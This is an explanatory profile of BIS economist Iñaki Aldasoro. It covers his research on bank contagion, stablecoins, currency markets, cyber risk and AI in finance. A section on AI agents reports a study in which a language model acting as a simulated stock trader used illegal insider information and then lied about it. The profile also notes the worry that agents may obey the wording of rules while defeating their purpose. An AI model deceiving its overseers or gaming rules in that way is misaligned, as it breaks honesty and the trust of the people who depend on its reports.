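# Iñaki Aldasoro: the career and research of an economist at the Bank for International Settlements

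## Who is Iñaki Aldasoro, and what does he do at the BIS?

Iñaki Aldasoro is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, Switzerland. He studies how trouble spreads through the financial system and, more recently, how new technology affects money and finance. He joined the BIS in October 2016 and is now a Principal Economist. In August 2026, the BIS listed him under Financial Stability Policy, part of its Monetary and Economic Department. Nearly all of his publications have co-authors.

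Two publications from the autumn of 2026 illustrate his range. *Financing the digital economy*, by Puriya Abbassi, Aldasoro and Sebastian Doerr, came out on 14 September. It deals with private credit, which consists of loans that investment funds and other non-bank lenders negotiate directly with companies. It explains how these lenders helped pay for the shift to digital business after 2020 by lending against cash flows and intangible assets. *Money and the architecture of trust*, which Aldasoro wrote alone, came out on 14 October. It starts from a single payment to explain how money works, following the credit theories of money, which treat money as a promise to pay rather than a commodity like gold.

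### The BIS and its publications

Central banks own the BIS, and it serves them as a bank, a meeting place and a research centre. Its stated purpose is to promote monetary and financial stability through international cooperation. It hosts the committees in which central bankers and supervisors agree on common standards, but it does not set any country's interest rates or supervise commercial banks. Its economists write largely for central bankers and supervisors.

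The Monetary and Economic Department does the economic research and policy analysis. Its deputy head, Gaston Gelos, runs Financial Stability Policy. According to the BIS, he leads its policy-based work on the financial sector and oversees the secretariats of three of the committees, those on the global financial system, markets and payments. Aldasoro's current post therefore puts him fairly close to the policy work.

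His work at the BIS appears in several formats, which carry different weight. A working paper is a full piece of research that sets out its data and method for other economists to examine, and it usually circulates before a journal has refereed it. A Bulletin is a short note on a current question. *Financing the AI boom*, a typical Bulletin by Aldasoro, Doerr and Daniel Rees dated 7 January 2026, runs to eight pages and opens with its key takeaways. Articles in the *Quarterly Review* fall somewhere between the two. They often use BIS statistics on international banking and debt, and many describe a pattern without trying to prove what caused it. The BIS Papers series is for longer studies, such as the one on money and trust.

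RePEc, a public database in which economists register their papers, lists 57 BIS publications under his name: 29 working papers, 15 *Quarterly Review* articles, 11 Bulletins and 2 BIS Papers. It does not yet include the two publications from autumn 2026. The BIS's own count was 61 in August 2026. Some of the difference may come from small items that RePEc leaves out, such as a boxed note on dollar funding that he wrote with Bryan Hardy and Sonya Zhu for the September 2023 *Quarterly Review*.

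BIS research carries a notice that the views are those of the authors and do not necessarily reflect those of the BIS or its member central banks. A forecast in a working paper by Aldasoro and three colleagues is therefore theirs, not the BIS's. Likewise, a speech by the BIS's general manager on stablecoins (digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar) is not evidence of what Aldasoro thinks about them. Because he rarely publishes alone, readers can seldom tell which author of a joint paper contributed which idea.

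### From Buenos Aires to Basel

Aldasoro earned his bachelor's and master's degrees in economics at the University of Buenos Aires and worked in economic consulting in Argentina from 2006 to 2008. He then moved to Germany, where he spent 2008-09 in the advanced studies programme of the Kiel Institute for the World Economy, a research institute that trains graduates in international economics.

Two of Aldasoro's papers came out of Kiel, and neither is about banks. He wrote *Less aid proliferation and more donor coordination?* (2009) with Peter Nunnenkamp and Rainer Thiele. Aid proliferation is donor governments' habit of spreading their money thinly over many countries and projects, which leaves a poor country's ministries dealing with many foreign agencies at once. The three asked whether donors had done anything about it and reported a "wide gap between words and deeds" in the subtitle.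 The *Journal of International Development* published the paper in 2010. EconPapers, which presents RePEc data, counts 45 citations for the journal version, more than for any of his papers on AI or stablecoins.

The other Kiel paper, *Inflation Differentials in the Euro Area and their Determinants* (2009), is easy to miss because he published it as Juan Ignacio Aldasoro. He and Václav Žďárek used data to study why prices rise faster in some euro countries than in others. These differences matter because the European Central Bank sets one interest rate for all members, and the real cost of borrowing is roughly that rate minus local inflation. Credit is therefore cheapest in real terms where prices are rising fastest. If the rate is 2%, a country with 1% inflation has a real rate of about 1%, while one with 4% inflation has a real rate of about minus 2%.

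He went from Kiel to Bruegel, a Brussels think tank on European economic policy, for 2009-10. He has a doctorate in economics from Goethe University Frankfurt, and he began to focus on banks while in Frankfurt. His first paper on them, *Input-output-based measures of systemic importance* (2013), with Ignazio Angeloni, appeared in the working paper series of SAFE, a financial research institute in the city. More of his papers on bank networks appeared there in 2015.

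In 2013 he also had short spells at the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The IMF spell ties in with a brief departure from his other research into public finance. *Vertical Fiscal Imbalances and the Accumulation of Government Debt* (2014), an IMF working paper he wrote with Mike Seiferling, examines how vertical fiscal imbalances relate to the build-up of government debt. These imbalances arise when regions and towns spend more than they raise in revenue and depend on central government for the rest. The worry is that a region has less reason to limit its spending when other people's taxes fund it. Also in 2014, he and Ester Faia published a short policy letter on the fiscal compact, the European treaty that tightened rules on deficits and debt. Its subtitle, "One law, multiple statistics", contrasts the single treaty with the different ways of measuring a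 government's debt.

His last job before Basel was as a consultant in 2015-16 at the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole. There he and eight co-authors wrote *Shedding light on dark markets* (2016), the first study of a new EU-wide dataset on over-the-counter derivatives. These are contracts, for instance on interest rates or on a company's default, that two parties agree privately rather than on an exchange. The markets were "dark" because the contracts were private, and in 2008 no outsider could say with confidence who owed what to whom. European law later required the parties to report their trades. The paper mainly describes what those reports contain rather than testing a theory. It has 96 citations on EconPapers, more than any other single entry under his name.

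### Posts and partners at the BIS

Aldasoro brought research from Frankfurt to the BIS. His first BIS working paper, on contagion between banks, appeared in 2016 and had circulated in the SAFE series in 2015. All four of his BIS working papers from 2016 and 2017 had co-authors from outside the BIS.

An older version of Aldasoro's website, whose newest entries date from December 2023, lists him as a Senior Economist in the Innovation and the Digital Economy unit. By 2025 he was a Principal Economist in the same unit, and the BIS listing of August 2026 shows his move to Financial Stability Policy. The older site gives his interests as banking, macroeconomics, systemic risk, interbank networks and financial stability. The newer version drops macroeconomics and interbank networks and adds money, non-bank financial institutions and financial innovation.

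His choice of co-authors changed in much the same way. RePEc lists every version of a paper separately, so the figures below count each study once. For example, one study of interbank networks, with Iván Alves, has six entries: two in the SAFE series, one each from the European Central Bank, the European Systemic Risk Board and the BIS, and a journal article.

| Main co-author | Joint works | Years | Chief subjects |
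|---|---|---|---|
| Torsten Ehlers | 8 | 2017-2020 | International banking, dollar funding |
| Leonardo Gambacorta | 11 | 2020-2026 | Cyber risk, AI |
| Sebastian Doerr | 13 | 2022-2026 | Non-bank lending, private credit, AI |

Ehlers, then also at the BIS, was his first regular co-author there. Five of their eight works are *Quarterly Review articles* that the two wrote alone, beginning with one on risk transfers in December 2017. They also made a BIS video in 2018 about where banks from outside the United States raised their $12.8 trillion of dollar funding. This total includes *Global banks, dollar funding, and regulation*, a 2022 journal article written with Egemen Eren, and its 2018 working paper version as one work. The last two new pieces with Ehlers, both from 2020, are about the swap lines through which central banks lend each other dollars in a crisis.

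Aldasoro's first two papers with Gambacorta also appeared that year, both on cyber risk, the risk of loss from attacks on information systems or from their failure. Gambacorta is much more established than Doerr, Aldasoro's other main current co-author. RePEc's *Author citation profiles* list both as BIS authors, Gambacorta with 183 papers and almost 9,000 citations and Doerr with 57 papers and 527 citations. Aldasoro's first work with Doerr was a 2022 article on non-bank lenders. They have now produced thirteen works together, including the September 2026 piece on private credit, which is on RePEc but not yet on Aldasoro's own list.

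Aldasoro, Doerr and Gambacorta have co-written five works. Four are about generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and the fifth is a Bulletin on turning financial assets into digital tokens. When Aldasoro and Doerr write without Gambacorta, their subject is nearly always who lends to whom and on what terms. Even their Bulletin on the AI boom is about how companies will finance their investment once their own cash flows no longer cover it.

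He has had no such regular co-author on stablecoins. He wrote about them with Perry Mehrling and Daniel Neilson in 2023, then twice with Rashad Ahmed, and with various BIS colleagues in between. In 2020 he worked with Paula Beltrán, Federico Grinberg and Tommaso Mancini-Griffoli on how international bank lending affects emerging markets. He wrote with Beltrán and Grinberg again in 2026, this time on stablecoin flows and currency markets. Both papers are about how money crossing a country's border affects its economy. He also worked with Ajit Desai on a study of AI agents, systems that plan and act with little human help, and the Bank of Canada issued a version of it alongside the BIS.

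Aldasoro has also written with Claudio Borio, who headed the Monetary and Economic Department for years. Their 2018 article with Mathias Drehmann on early warning signs of banking crises has 81 citations. Aldasoro rarely publishes alone. Before the paper on money and trust, the only solo work in his RePEc list was a four-page comment from 2022 on someone else's study of investment funds.

In early November 2026, RePEc's citation profiles gave him 68 papers, 956 citations and an h-index of 16 (sixteen papers with at least sixteen citations each). About one citation in twenty comes from his own later work. The totals are probably too low, because RePEc calls its citation project experimental and has analysed only a minority of the works it lists. They also lag behind his current work. By spring 2025, RePEc's announcement service had circulated 47 of his working papers, filing 33 under banking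 and 4 under artificial intelligence (a paper can go under several headings). His interbank network paper with Alves is his third most cited, after the derivatives study and the article with Borio, and has 80 citations. His most cited AI papers have 13 or fewer, and most of those are under three years old.

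## What has he found about how stress spreads through banks, other lenders and stablecoins?

Aldasoro first studied the loans that banks make to one another. A bank with spare cash lends it, often overnight, to a bank that is short, and takes a loss if the borrower fails. After the crisis of 2007-08, many economists mapped these loans to see how far one bank's failure could spread. His later results suggested that forced sales of assets mattered more than interbank loans.

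### A model of twenty banks

In *Bank Networks*, Aldasoro, Delli Gatti and Faia (2016) modelled 20 banks with the deposits and equity of the 20 largest banks in the euro area. Each bank decides how much cash to hold, how much to lend to and borrow from other banks, and how much to put into non-liquid assets, which are hard to sell quickly and represent the financing of the wider economy. Returns on these assets vary between banks, from 0 to 15%, so banks with good investments tend to borrow from banks with poor ones.

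Two rules limit the choice. A bank must hold cash worth at least 10% of its deposits. It must also have equity worth at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets, a total in which non-liquid assets count in full and interbank loans at a fifth. Within these limits, each bank maximises its expected utility, which is approximately:

E[U(π)] ≈ E[π]^(1−σ) / (1−σ) − (σ/2) · E[π]^−(1+σ) · Var(π)

Here π is profit and σ, which the authors set at 2, measures how much the bank dislikes risk. The first term rises with expected profit and the second penalizes uncertainty about it, so banks lend and invest less when profits become harder to predict.

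The interbank interest rate then moves until the total banks want to lend equals the total they want to borrow, which happens at 2.98%. An algorithm matches the biggest lender with the biggest borrower for as much as both want, then repeats with the amounts left over. Only 7.4% of the possible links form, and three banks make up a core that connects the others. Real interbank markets are also sparse and have a core, but the sparseness is weak support for the model because the matching rule produces few links by design.

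The authors start a crisis by cutting the value of the non-liquid assets, using 1,000 random sets of losses. A bank that cannot repay its interbank loans passes the loss to its lenders. Other banks see that defaults have become more likely and hoard cash, which leaves borrowers unable to refinance. Banks that no longer meet the equity rule must sell non-liquid assets. These sales lower the price, so every bank that holds the same assets records a loss, and some must sell too. The price equals exp(−βS), where S is total sales, and the authors choose β so that selling everything would cut the price by 10%.

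They measure systemic risk as the share of the system's assets that belongs to banks that default. Raising the cash requirement reduces it fastest. Banks then lend less to each other and buy fewer non-liquid assets, which limits both chains of default and fire sales but also reduces investment in the wider economy. Raising the equity requirement reduces investment much less. Most of its benefit comes between 10% and 13%, and beyond that systemic risk hardly changes. The authors take this as general support for Basel III, the international rules that regulators drew up after the crisis, which combine both kinds of requirement.

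The finding that a higher equity requirement reduces risk with less loss of investment assumes that banks can raise equity without cost. If they can't, Aldasoro and his co-authors acknowledge, banks might meet the requirement partly by shrinking their assets, and investment would fall further. The model also has no central bank to lend to banks that run short of cash, which probably makes the cash requirement look more useful than it would be in practice. When fire sales are removed from the model and banks are indifferent to risk, a higher cash requirement increases systemic risk instead of reducing it, because banks that are short of cash borrow more from the others.

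### Many networks at once

A single map of interbank exposures doesn't show the different ways banks are connected. In *Multiplex interbank networks and systemic importance*, Aldasoro and Alves (2015) used regulators' data on exposures between 54 large European banks at the end of 2011. They split the network into layers by instrument (loans and securities, derivatives, and off-balance-sheet items such as guarantees) and by maturity (under a year, over a year, or unspecified).

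Banks with many links in one layer tended to have many in the others. The correlation between pairs of layers ranged from 0.69 to 0.92 for banks' numbers of incoming links and from 0.39 to 0.77 for outgoing links. A likely reason is that two banks that already have credit limits and legal agreements with each other can easily add another kind of business, though a single snapshot cannot confirm this. But on the outgoing version of PageRank, which gives more weight to links with important banks, a bank's position in short-term derivatives had no significant correlation with its position in any other layer.

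To measure systemic importance, the two borrowed a tool that Wassily Leontief devised to trace how demand for one industry's products, say cars, raises demand for another's, say steel. Aldasoro had first applied it to banks with Angeloni. Let A be a table showing what share of each bank's funding comes from each of the others. If a bank's assets shrink by one euro, the effect on its lenders is in A, the effect on their lenders is in A², and so on. The total is:

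I + A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹

Adding up a bank's column in this table gives its effect on the whole system, including itself. Since A is the sum of one table for each layer, the method also shows how much each layer contributes. Off-balance-sheet items made up only about a seventh of exposures, but they were a major source of systemic importance for certain banks. A supervisor who saw only the total would miss this. In the journal version, Aldasoro and Alves (2018) suggest using the breakdown to tailor policy.

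### From interbank loans to fire sales

These indices rank banks by how much they could spread losses. To estimate how large the losses might be, *Contagion Accounting* (Aldasoro, Hüser and Kok, 2020) uses confidential European Central Bank data on the 26 largest euro area banking groups in early 2016, which together held 59% of the area's bank assets. It assumes a 5% fall in the price of everything in their trading books, the assets that banks hold to trade rather than keep to maturity. The initial loss is 1.5% of the banks' total assets, or 30% of their equity, which was a little under 5% of assets.

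Banks then try to return to their old leverage. For example, a hypothetical bank with assets of 100, debt of 95 and equity of 5 has assets worth 20 times its equity. If it loses 1, its assets fall to 99 and its equity to 4, a ratio of almost 25. To return to 20, it can keep only 80 of assets, so it sells 19 and uses the money to repay debt. (The paper defines leverage as debt over equity, which starts at 19 here and leads to the same sale.) In a rival model by Cont and Schaanning, banks sell only once their leverage reaches a threshold, so small losses would cause no sales.

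The 26 banks would sell 84% of their trading books in this way, but the sales cost them only another 1.3% of equity because the assumed effect on prices is tiny. In the baseline, selling €1 trillion of government bonds lowers their price by about 0.014%. If the effect is 100 times larger, the median bank's loss from other banks' sales rises from 0.6% of its equity to 63%. Under the assumptions of an earlier study by Greenwood, Landier and Thesmar, which also let banks sell all their assets rather than only the trading book, the loss is about five times equity. The 1.3% is therefore a poor guide to how bad a fire sale could be, and Aldasoro and colleagues call for better estimates of price effects.

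Their result on interbank loans is less sensitive to this. Without fire sales, the links between the banks shrink the system's balance sheet by an extra 0.03%. With fire sales, the balance sheet shrinks by 28.1% ignoring the links and by 28.6% counting them.

This weakens the case for concentrating on interbank loans but does not settle the question. The effect is small partly because these banks' exposures to one another averaged only 2.5% of their assets, whereas interbank lending was 23.7% of assets in the model by Aldasoro, Delli Gatti and Faia. It is also small because all 26 banks survive the 5% shock. An interbank lender loses most when a borrower defaults, but the authors exclude defaults to keep the mathematics simple, and they also leave out cash hoarding. They show only that interbank links add little to a severe shock that every bank survives.

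### Dollars and non-bank lenders

At the BIS, Aldasoro turned to stress in global banks' dollar funding, the subject of his papers with Ehlers and Egemen Eren. A bank in Paris or Tokyo that lends in dollars has few dollar depositors, so it borrows dollars, often for short periods, from American money market funds, or swaps its own currency for them. If those lenders pull back, the bank can run out of dollars while it is still solvent. Its own central bank cannot create more, which is why swap lines between central banks matter.

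The lenders in these markets are often not banks. EconPapers lists a 2020 *Quarterly Review* article on the cross-border links between banks and non-bank financial institutions, and in 2025 the *Review of Finance* published his study with Doerr and Haonan Zhou of non-bank lending during crises. According to *Stablecoins and safe asset prices* (Ahmed and Aldasoro, 2025), Aldasoro and Doerr also found that one type of money market funds' lending against securities closely tracks hedge funds' bets against Treasury futures. This pattern is a sign of a common trade in which hedge funds buy US government bonds with borrowed money, sell futures on them and keep the small difference in price. Cash that savers consider safe is thus financing leveraged bets, and if the money market funds stopped lending, the hedge funds might have to sell their bonds quickly.

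### Why a stablecoin trades at a dollar

A stablecoin issuer works much like a money market fund. It takes in dollars, invests them mostly in short-term government debt and similar assets, and promises to redeem each token at par, for one dollar. In *On par*, Aldasoro, Mehrling and Neilson (2023) concluded that the difficulty in keeping that promise is liquidity rather than solvency. An issuer may own enough to repay everyone, but its token can still fall below a dollar if the issuer cannot turn its assets into dollars when holders want them. USDC, the second-largest dollar stablecoin, briefly lost its peg in March 2023 when Silicon Valley Bank, which held part of its reserves, collapsed. A solvent bank that is short of cash can usually borrow from the central bank, but a stablecoin issuer cannot.

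Stablecoin holders who doubt an issuer have a reason to redeem before everyone else does, so it matters what they know about the reserves. Aldasoro studied this with Rashad Ahmed and Chanelle Duley in *Public information and stablecoin runs* (2024). Of the two biggest issuers, Circle publishes USDC's holdings security by security, while Tether, which issues USDT, discloses a good deal less. Aldasoro's work on turning assets such as government bonds into digital tokens is so far mainly in short policy pieces, including Bulletins from 2023 and 2025.

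### Stablecoins and Treasury bills

By December 2025 stablecoin issuers held $153 billion of Treasury bills, the US government's short-term debt. They had bought $33 billion of them that year, about as much as the largest investors. Ahmed and Aldasoro asked whether such purchases push down the bills' yield, the return to a buyer. Simply comparing inflows into stablecoins with yields is misleading, because interest rates also influence demand for stablecoins and the same news can move both. In that comparison, an inflow of $3.5 billion appears to lower yields by 25 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), about as much as a typical cut in the Federal Reserve's interest rate.

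The two therefore looked for inflows that had nothing to do with the Treasury market. They took an index of crypto prices, removed the movements that shares, interest rates, the dollar, oil, gold and other financial data could explain, and used the running total of what remained to isolate those inflows. If crypto prices boom for reasons unrelated to other markets, traders want more stablecoins and issuers buy more bills, so any change in the yield should come from those purchases. The method builds on *Stablecoins, money market funds and monetary policy* (Aldasoro, Cornelli, Ferrari Minesso and colleagues, 2024), which found that such crypto shocks change the size of the stablecoin market but do not affect money market funds or traditional markets.

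With this approach, an inflow of $3.5 billion over five days lowers the yield on three-month bills by about 2.5 basis points (bp) within 10 days and 3.5 bp after that. The effect is 5 to 8 bp when bills are scarce, for example when the government nears its legal debt limit and issues fewer. When bills are plentiful, the estimate is not statistically different from zero.

This is a large effect for $3.5 billion. Studies of the Federal Reserve's bond purchases find that $100 billion lowers long-term yields by 5 to 15 bp, so the stablecoin effect is roughly ten times larger per dollar. Ahmed and Aldasoro acknowledge the gap and attribute part of it to short-term markets being more sensitive, citing a study in which foreign central banks' withdrawal of $3 billion moved borrowing costs by 2 to 6 bp. They say scarcity explains much of the rest. If they are right, the price effects in *Contagion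 Accounting* look too small. A 3 bp change in yield moves the price of a three-month bill by less than 0.01%, but in that paper's baseline, selling government bonds worth a hundred times the $3.5 billion moves their price by even less.

It is harder to tell whether the crypto shocks are separate from everything else that affects bills. The authors look at four events that caused large flows, including the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX in 2022 and Donald Trump's election in 2024. Stablecoin flows and bill yields moved after these events, while broader financial conditions changed little. The FTX collapse is a good test, but the election is a poor one because it also changed expectations about taxes and government borrowing. The authors accept that their controls may not fully capture investors' appetite for risk, and they have only about four years of data.

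In the August 2025 version of the paper, Ahmed and Aldasoro reported that outflows raise yields by two to three times as much as inflows lower them. In the main text of the February 2026 version, they give no such estimate and say only that outflows may have the larger effect under stress, when issuers cannot choose when to sell. The effect of outflows matters for financial stability because the danger is a run that forces an issuer to sell its bills.

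Their projection may also be too low. They calculate that if the sector grows tenfold to $2 trillion, a large inflow would lower yields by about 8 to 11 bp. But they assume the variance of flows grows tenfold, which makes a typical large flow only about three times bigger. If flows grew in proportion to the sector, the same calculation would give 25 to 35 bp.

### Stablecoins and currencies

More than 70% of the net money flowing into dollar stablecoins comes from other currencies, so buying a stablecoin usually means buying dollars. In *Stablecoin flows and spillovers to FX markets*, Aldasoro, Beltran and Grinberg (2026) collected daily data from 64 crypto exchanges on four stablecoins and 27 currencies, from January 2021 to November 2025. They compared the price of buying a stablecoin directly with local currency to the cost of first buying dollars in the ordinary market and then using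 them to buy the stablecoin. For USDT, the gap averaged 0.3% in euros and 4.5% in Nigerian naira. Gaps tend to be widest where inflation is high or the government restricts the movement of capital.

Causation is hard to establish here too, because people who expect their currency to fall buy stablecoins, so the fall and the purchases can have the same cause. Aldasoro and his co-authors address this by using surprises in other countries. Some traders work across several currencies and can convert only so much at a time. When demand drops in one country, they move their business to another, and flows there change although nothing local has happened. To isolate these changes, the researchers remove factors common to all currencies from the foreign surprises and use what is left. The method would go wrong if a scare hit a few neighbouring countries together and the common factors failed to capture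 it.

They estimate that a 1% increase in net inflows widens the price gap by about 40 bp, weakens the local currency by 5 bp and adds 5 to 10 bp to the extra cost of borrowing dollars through currency swaps. Non-US banks get some of their dollars through these swaps, which connects stablecoins to the older research on banks. In the model, firms that trade in both markets link the two. When these firms take on more stablecoin business, they have less room on their balance sheets for swaps and charge more for them. Halving the cost of holding positions across the two markets would cut the effect on swaps by about half and the effect on exchange rates by about a third.

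The effects grow when the trading firms lose money, because they then have less capital to absorb the next shock. In the paper's simulations, the effects can be several times larger when a surge in flows coincides with trouble redeeming stablecoins, as in the collapse of the TerraUSD stablecoin in May 2022.

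## What risks does he see from cyber attacks and AI in finance?

A cyber attack can stop a bank's payments even when its loans are sound. Aldasoro began studying cyber risk in 2020 with Gambacorta and with Paolo Giudici and Thomas Leach of the University of Pavia. They first tried to measure what cyber incidents cost, which is hard because most firms don't disclose it. In his later work on AI, he raises a concern also found in the cyber studies, that many institutions may depend on the same few suppliers.

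### What an incident costs

*The drivers of cyber risk* (2020) draws on 115,415 incidents that Advisen, a commercial data company, had collected from news reports, legal information services and governments. The incidents include accidents, such as a failed software upgrade, as well as attacks. Only 3,228, under 3%, had all the information needed to study costs. Among these, the average cost was $12.4 million but the median was about $100,000, so a few very large losses dominate the average.

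The authors estimated this equation:

log(Cost) = β₀ + β₁·FirmSize + β₂·Connections + β₃·Malicious + fixed effects + error

FirmSize is the logarithm of the firm's revenue. Connections is the number of losses with the same root cause, and Malicious is 1 for an attack and 0 for an accident. The fixed effects control for differences between years, sectors and types of incident.

A firm with ten times another's revenue loses about 70% more per incident (an estimated elasticity of about 0.23), so large firms lose much less in proportion to their size. Attacks cost about 40% less than accidents on average, though this estimate is only weakly significant. At the 90th percentile of costs, however, attacks are about 70% more expensive. Aldasoro and his co-authors think this is because security tools stop most attackers early, while the few who get through can do great damage.

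The evidence on linked incidents is weaker. In the main estimate, each additional linked loss raises the cost by about 2%, but the result is no longer statistically significant once the authors allow for similarities among incidents from the same year or the same event. They also test whether the relationship is curved, and write that costs rise until about 25 losses are linked and then fall. But the coefficients printed in the working paper (−0.050 on the number of links, +0.001 on its square) imply that costs fall first and then rise.

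Cyber incidents involving cryptocurrencies cost more than other incidents. The paper reports a difference of 128%, but its equation is in logarithms, so the coefficient of 1.285 implies about 3.6 times the cost. Attacks on crypto exchanges were more likely one or two weeks after the price of bitcoin was high.

Costs were lower in sectors that train staff in IT, employ more IT specialists and buy more cloud services. The data behind this are thin, because the figures on skills and cloud use are sector averages from OECD countries that do not include the United States, where 86% of the incidents took place. The authors also warn that a big cloud provider can fend off small attacks better than most of its customers could, but if it fails, they all fail together. Past incidents offer little evidence on a failure of that size.

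### Is finance safer than other sectors?

Finance and insurance had 27,792 of the incidents, more than any other sector. Their average known loss was $1.7 million, against $2.6 million for all sectors. The authors attribute the lower losses to regulation and heavier investment in IT. That is plausible, but reporting rules could also explain the pattern. If banks must disclose small incidents that a hotel chain would keep quiet, banks will have more recorded incidents and a lower average loss. Finance's share of incidents also varies by source. It is 24% in the Advisen data, but *Rise of Cyber Events and Digital Fraud in Financial Sector* (2026) puts it at about 10% over the past decade, using public data from 162 countries.

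To judge whether sectors spend enough on protection, Aldasoro and his co-authors adapted a model by Gordon and Loeb. A sector chooses its spending c to maximise

λ·[v − v/(αc + 1)^β] − c

where λ is the loss it expects in a year, v is the probability of an incident without protection (set at 1), and α and β describe how well spending works. On this measure finance spends 6% of revenue when 1% would be enough. The comparison is rough, since the spending figures come from a general survey of IT investment. It also counts only the sector's own losses. When a bank's systems go down, its customers and other banks suffer too, and the authors accept that the best level of spending for society is therefore higher.

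*Operational and cyber risks in the financial sector* (2020) uses better data, which come from the banks themselves. It covers more than 700,000 operational losses, from causes such as fraud, mis-selling and system failures. Each loss was at least €20,000, and 74 large banks reported them for 2002 to 2017 to ORX, a consortium that shares such records anonymously. ORX has no "cyber" label, so the paper uses its categories to make a low and a high estimate of cyber losses. The low estimate covers almost 14,000 events. The high estimate adds categories that also contain robbery and cheque fraud.

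On either estimate, cyber losses are a small part of the total, though they jumped around 2016. Their share of extreme losses may be much larger. Aldasoro and his co-authors calculate value-at-risk, the yearly loss that banks should exceed only once in a thousand years. For cyber losses, a simple formula based on averages and standard deviations gives 0.25 to 0.65% of gross income. A second method fits one distribution to the number of losses and another, which allows for more extreme values, to their size. It gives up to 4.2%, about a third of the value-at-risk for all operational losses.

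The "third" is thus the top of a wide range, and sixteen years of records are a weak guide to a loss expected once in a thousand years. The latest years in such data will also usually look safer than they were, because losses are recorded late. Banks took 251 days on average to discover an operational loss and another 184 to enter it in their books, although technology failures took only 139 days for both steps.

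### What central banks expected from generative AI

In January 2024, Aldasoro, Doerr, Gambacorta and three others surveyed the heads of information security at central banks. *Generative artificial intelligence and cyber security in central banking* (2024) reports that 71% of the 32 respondents already used generative AI and another 26% planned to within two years. But the question was about "AI systems", so some of the 71% may have had older tools in mind. Only 19% had a strategy for adopting the technology.

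Three-quarters of respondents agreed, at least partly, that AI would bring their institution more benefits than risks. They most often chose detecting cyber threats as a benefit (57%). For cyber security in particular, they rated automating routine tasks as the top advantage, followed by faster responses to attacks. They most feared social engineering, in which an attacker tricks staff into giving access (for instance with a faked voice), and leaks of confidential data. They also worried about finding people who know both AI and security. There were so few respondents that each accounts for about three percentage points, and the answers are expectations from a time when few had much experience with these tools.

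Aldasoro and his co-authors expected generative AI to make attacks faster and more frequent, and to let less skilled attackers carry out simple but effective ones. It could also help attackers write new variants of malicious software that evade detectors trained to recognise known code. A central bank that defends itself with AI gives attackers another target, since they can try to corrupt the system's training data.

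### Four generations of technology

Aldasoro's broadest work on AI is *Intelligent financial system* (2024), written with Gambacorta, Anton Korinek, Vatsala Shreeti and Merlin Stein, with a journal version in 2025. The paper treats finance as a way of processing information. Lenders, insurers and traders each know a little about who can repay, what may go wrong and what a firm is worth, and markets turn this scattered knowledge into prices that guide where money goes. Finance has therefore tended to adopt better information technology early, from double-entry bookkeeping to computers.

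The paper examines four generations of technology in four functions of finance. The table lists the main uses of these technologies and the chief danger to the financial system as a whole.

| Technology | Lending | Insurance | Asset management | Payments | Danger to the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based programs | Risk analysis | Risk analysis | Automated trading | Fraud detection | Herding and cascades of selling |
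| Machine learning | Cheaper credit assessment | Pricing risk, spotting fraud | Trading on new kinds of data | Managing liquidity | Similar models, few suppliers, opaque decisions |
| Generative AI | Scoring from text and other unstructured data | Risk analysis, compliance | Automated advice | Identity and money-laundering checks | Uniform decisions, effects of job losses |
| AI agents | Designing and selling products | Designing and selling products | Faster processing of information | Faster payments | Misalignment |

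The oldest risk comes from automatic trading rules, which do not require AI. In October 1987, many American institutions had programs that sold shares when prices fell below a set level. The first sales pushed prices down, which triggered more sales. Fire sales work the same way in Aldasoro's bank models, except that a capital requirement triggers them instead of a computer rule.

Machine learning could bring back the cloud problem from the 2020 study in a form that is harder to see. Good data are expensive to collect, so a few large companies supply them to many firms. Firms that train similar algorithms on similar data will tend to reach similar conclusions, and may all sell at once. If they also rent their models from the same supplier, one fault or attack can hit them all. *Financial intelligence*, a later summary, calls this a single point of failure and suggests that regulators run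 stress tests in which many firms use the same AI. The argument is sound, but the evidence is no better than it was for the cloud, because nobody has measured how similar banks' models are.

### Agents that obey the letter of a rule

AI agents add the risk of misalignment, a gap between the goal a system pursues and what people want from it. An agent told to maximise profit may ignore everything its instructions leave out, such as the stability of the market. Adding rules may not be enough because, according to Aldasoro and colleagues, a very capable agent could learn to satisfy the wording of a regulation while defeating its purpose. Human bankers do this too, and much of financial regulation is a response to it, but the researchers worry that an agent could become far better at it than any human.

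Their one experimental example comes from Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023). In a simulation, a language model acting as a stock trader used inside information although it had been told this was illegal, then lied about it. The researchers had deliberately put the model under pressure, so the result shows that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it would be in a bank.

In an appendix, Aldasoro and his co-authors consider whether AI agents would have made the 2008 crisis worse, taking its main causes in turn. Banks misjudged risk, and although agents could have read more information, their errors might have been correlated. Supervisors could not follow complex products, and agents would have added complexity, though supervisors could have used AI too. Banks were closely connected, and agents might have created more hidden links or spotted the existing ones in time. Bankers'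 incentives clashed with the public interest, and an agent's incentives could have been better or worse aligned with it.

They conclude that widespread use of agents could make a crisis more severe. Most of the entries describe effects that could either worsen or ease a crisis, so the conclusion depends on the authors' view that the safeguards were missing in 2024: models were opaque, the industry was concentrated, and alignment was "mostly unsolved". The exercise is useful as a list of conditions to check, but it cannot be used to estimate how much worse 2008 would have been.

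The paper's account of agents has dated quickly. In mid-2024 it reported that prototypes existed mainly in coding, and that agents with open goals and little supervision were hardly in use. It presented this as an opportunity to set up oversight first. Much of that time to prepare has passed, as by late 2026 agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they sometimes work in large teams.

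### How AI could reach banks through the economy

A bank that doesn't use AI could still suffer if the technology leaves its borrowers unable to repay their loans. Aldasoro and his co-authors cite the precedent of the 1920s, when machines displaced more than 10% of the American workforce from farming. They say the many mortgage defaults that followed played an important part in the crisis of 1929.

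In their benign scenario, AI raises productivity moderately, by amounts that Aldasoro has modelled elsewhere. Some workers and firms fall behind on their loans, but growth makes debts easier to service, and banks can cope.

In the disruptive scenario, agents learn to do virtually all the tasks that people do. Output soars while the value of labour collapses. The damage then reaches banks by several routes:

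- Workers lose income and default on mortgages and consumer loans.
- New companies built around AI take revenue from established firms, which default in turn.
- Very fast growth could raise interest rates tenfold, making loans harder to repay.
- Governments, which rely heavily on taxing wages, lose revenue, and investors begin to doubt their debt.

Countries without leading AI firms would also fall behind, and political unrest could make all of this worse.

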